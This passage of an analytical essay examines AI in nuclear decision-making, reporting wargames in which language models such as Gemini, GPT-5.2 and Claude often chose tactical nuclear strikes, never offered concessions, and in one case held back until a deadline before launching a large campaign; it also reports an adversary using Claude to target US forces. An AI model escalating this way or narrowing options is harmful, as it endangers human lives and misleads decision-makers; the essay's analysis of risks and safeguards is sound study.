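| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing badly.

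Deadlines appeared to change GPT-5.2's behaviour greatly. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign just before time ran out. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have made it seem far more cautious than it was in the games with them.

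### From a wargame to a real adviser

The 95% figure does not show how often AI advisers would recommend nuclear weapons, mainly because Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Whichever side took the more aggressive action gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. Winning did not depend on how many people survived, so a human player who wanted to win might have used nuclear weapons too. The models' briefings also described one of the leaders as erratic and dangerously tolerant of risk. The small number of games is a minor problem, since the 95% confidence interval, calculated as for AISI's tests, still runs from about 77% to 99%.

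The models also played leaders rather than advisers, and Payne himself writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. An AI adviser's answers may depend heavily on its instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in a wargame design from an earlier study. This is encouraging, but it means that a careless change to the instructions could lead a model that had advised restraint to recommend escalation.

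The games are more useful for finding weaknesses that a government should test for, such as the complete absence of concessions. President Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. If an AI adviser gave a president five options and none involved giving anything up, the president would still decide, but from a list that left out the kind of option that helped in 1962.

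A government could give experienced officers the same simulated emergency, with and without a model's advice, and compare their decisions. It should vary the deadline and include some cases in which the advice is plainly wrong. Unlike a game between two models, this test would show how much the model changes people's decisions.

### How a crisis could get out of hand

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. After officers detect an attack and brief the president, only a few minutes may remain to make a decision. Faster analysis could leave more time to think.

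In Iran, however, the US military appears to have used the time it saved to attack more targets. Academics call the shortening of planning from weeks to minutes "decision compression", according to The Decoder. Once one side can plan an attack in minutes, its rival has to worry about losing its weapons just as quickly, and may decide it cannot wait for people to deliberate.

Suppose two nuclear powers both use AI to recommend how to respond to the other's military movements. One holds an exercise near the border. The rival's system estimates a small chance that the exercise is cover for an attack and recommends moving missile launchers out of their bases so they are harder to hit. The first country's system detects the launchers leaving, classifies this as preparation to fire, and recommends putting bombers on alert. Officers on both sides approve these reasonable precautions because delay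 seems riskier, and by evening both countries are ready for a war that neither wanted.

A simple model shows why speed matters. If each side answers a move with one that is k times as strong, then after n exchanges the response is

kⁿ

times as strong as the original move. Let k be 1.2, so that each side slightly overreacts. If people take six hours over each reply, there are four exchanges in a day, and the response roughly doubles. If AI systems reply every hour, there are 24 exchanges, and it becomes about 80 times as strong. But if k is 0.8, so that each side does a little less than the other, the same 24 exchanges shrink the response to less than 1% of the original. Automation makes a crisis either grow or fade faster, depending on how the systems react.

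Payne's results suggest that models can differ greatly in how readily they escalate. A game between two copies of Claude ended in seven turns after rapid nuclear escalation, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. Across all the games, a nuclear-level action led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time. Rivals may also use the same model without knowing it. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports Anthropic's disclosure that an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target US naval forces.

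Something similar has already happened in financial markets. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by hundreds of points within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one important market helped stop the fall, and prices soon recovered. Countries in a crisis have no similar mechanism that can pause both sides at once.

AI could also make a crisis more dangerous even without recommending any action. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the debate about launch authority distracts from "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. AI could help predict a launch and find the weapons involved. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, raises the possibility that AI could one day make submarines much easier to find.

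Countries rely on hidden nuclear weapons to deter attack, since an enemy that cannot destroy them all has to expect retaliation. A country that thought its rival could find these weapons would have a reason to fire them early in a crisis, before losing them. An AI system that only sorts images to help the rival find them could therefore make nuclear war more likely, even with no authority to act. The country might fire early even if the system worked less well than it feared.

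### The case for better warning

AI could also prevent an accidental war. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems are already semi-automated, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. The choice is therefore between older and newer automation.

A false alarm in November 1979 gives this argument some support. Data from a training exercise appeared on live American screens as a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. An AI system might have made the same check in seconds.

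In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. A better system might never have raised the alarm, but Petrov might have found the alarm harder to doubt if the system had reported it with great confidence.

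Even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Let p be the chance of an attack on a given day, h the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is one in a million, h is 99% and f is one in 100,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then about 9%. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would rise to about 50%, a large improvement that would still leave about half of all alarms false.

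Whether the improvement makes anyone safer depends on how leaders respond to it. If they had a 1% chance of retaliating against a false alarm from the old system, but a 20% chance with the new one because they trusted it more, the risk of launching by mistake would double. The West Point cadets also gave more weight to an adviser they believed was well tested, so any trial of a warning system should measure how much it changes leaders' trust.

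Engineers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so they can only train a system on data from ordinary days, test launches and simulations. The system may become extremely good at dismissing familiar false alarms, but nobody can be sure how it would classify signals from the first day of an actual war.

The best use for AI here is therefore to look for reasons to doubt an alarm. A system that only checked whether independent sensors agreed, and could not raise the alert level, might have helped during the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. It could still make a disastrous mistake by dismissing a real attack, but a country whose hidden weapons can survive a first strike has time to wait for confirmation.

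### The limits in force

Automated nuclear retaliation is an old idea. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, the system left the final step to officers in a protected bunker. A country has more reason to want such a system if it fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. ChinaTalk's introduction suggests that Russia needs automation in its nuclear chain of command while the United States does not.

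In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, published in War on the Rocks. But it was a political statement, not a treaty, and it gave neither country a way to check the other's systems. It also covers only the decision itself, so a president would still count as in control if an AI system supplied the warning, the assessment and the list of options, and left four minutes to choose.

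US law goes slightly further. In a defence act passed in December 2024, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy also mentions checking that orders come from the command authorities, which matters because AI can now imitate voices convincingly. But it states only in general terms what AI "should not" do, and leaves the military to work out what this means for each system.

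A Pentagon rule, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons more generally. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals in cases of urgent military need. Because the directive is about weapons, it does little to restrain a system like Maven, which recommends targets for people to attack.

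Suppliers can set limits too, but the Pentagon replaced Anthropic after the company refused to allow Claude in autonomous weapons. A defence secretary could rescind the directive without asking Congress, so writing its main requirements into law would make them harder to remove.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that countries need to turn the broad principle of human control into practical safeguards. For example, they could agree that AI may not raise a nuclear alert level, that at least one source of warning must reach officers without passing through AI, and that leaders must be able to see the evidence behind an assessment. A country could adopt these rules alone, since none of them would stop it from retaliating after a real attack.

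How urgently it should do so depends on how far AI has already spread into nuclear systems. Scharre and Depp say that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, is more worried. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, it says that integration is under way without the frameworks needed to manage it, and calls for every nuclear power to review its systems. Both may be right, since a low-priority project can still introduce a serious fault. Much of this work is secret, so a review by people with full access would be far more informative than further debate among outsiders.

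### Whether a nuclear war would be existential

A nuclear war could kill more people than any event in history and still not be existential in Bostrom's sense, if the survivors eventually rebuilt. The death toll depends heavily on how much smoke from burning cities reaches the upper atmosphere. In *Nature Food* in 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine as smoke blocked sunlight. Other scientists, including a Los Alamos National Laboratory group that modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan, expect much less smoke to rise high enough to cool the planet for years.

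Even under the higher estimate, billions of people would survive, so most researchers consider extinction unlikely. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at about one in 1,000. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median nuclear expert gave a 0.55% chance that nuclear war would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 0.074%.

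Those figures combine the chance of a nuclear war with the chance that it would be an existential catastrophe, and people disagree about both. They also disagree about whether civilisation would recover, and there is no known case of an industrial civilisation rebuilding after losing most of its people. Survivors would still have books, tools and farmland, but they might face ruined trade, further wars and governments willing to do almost anything to restore order.

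AI in military command mainly affects the chance that a nuclear war starts. Suppose, for illustration, that it raised that chance from 0.5% to 1% a year, and that one nuclear war in 100 would be existential. This would add a one in 200 risk of nuclear war each year and a one in 20,000 existential risk. Most governments would find the added risk of war unacceptable even if they were certain that humanity would recover.
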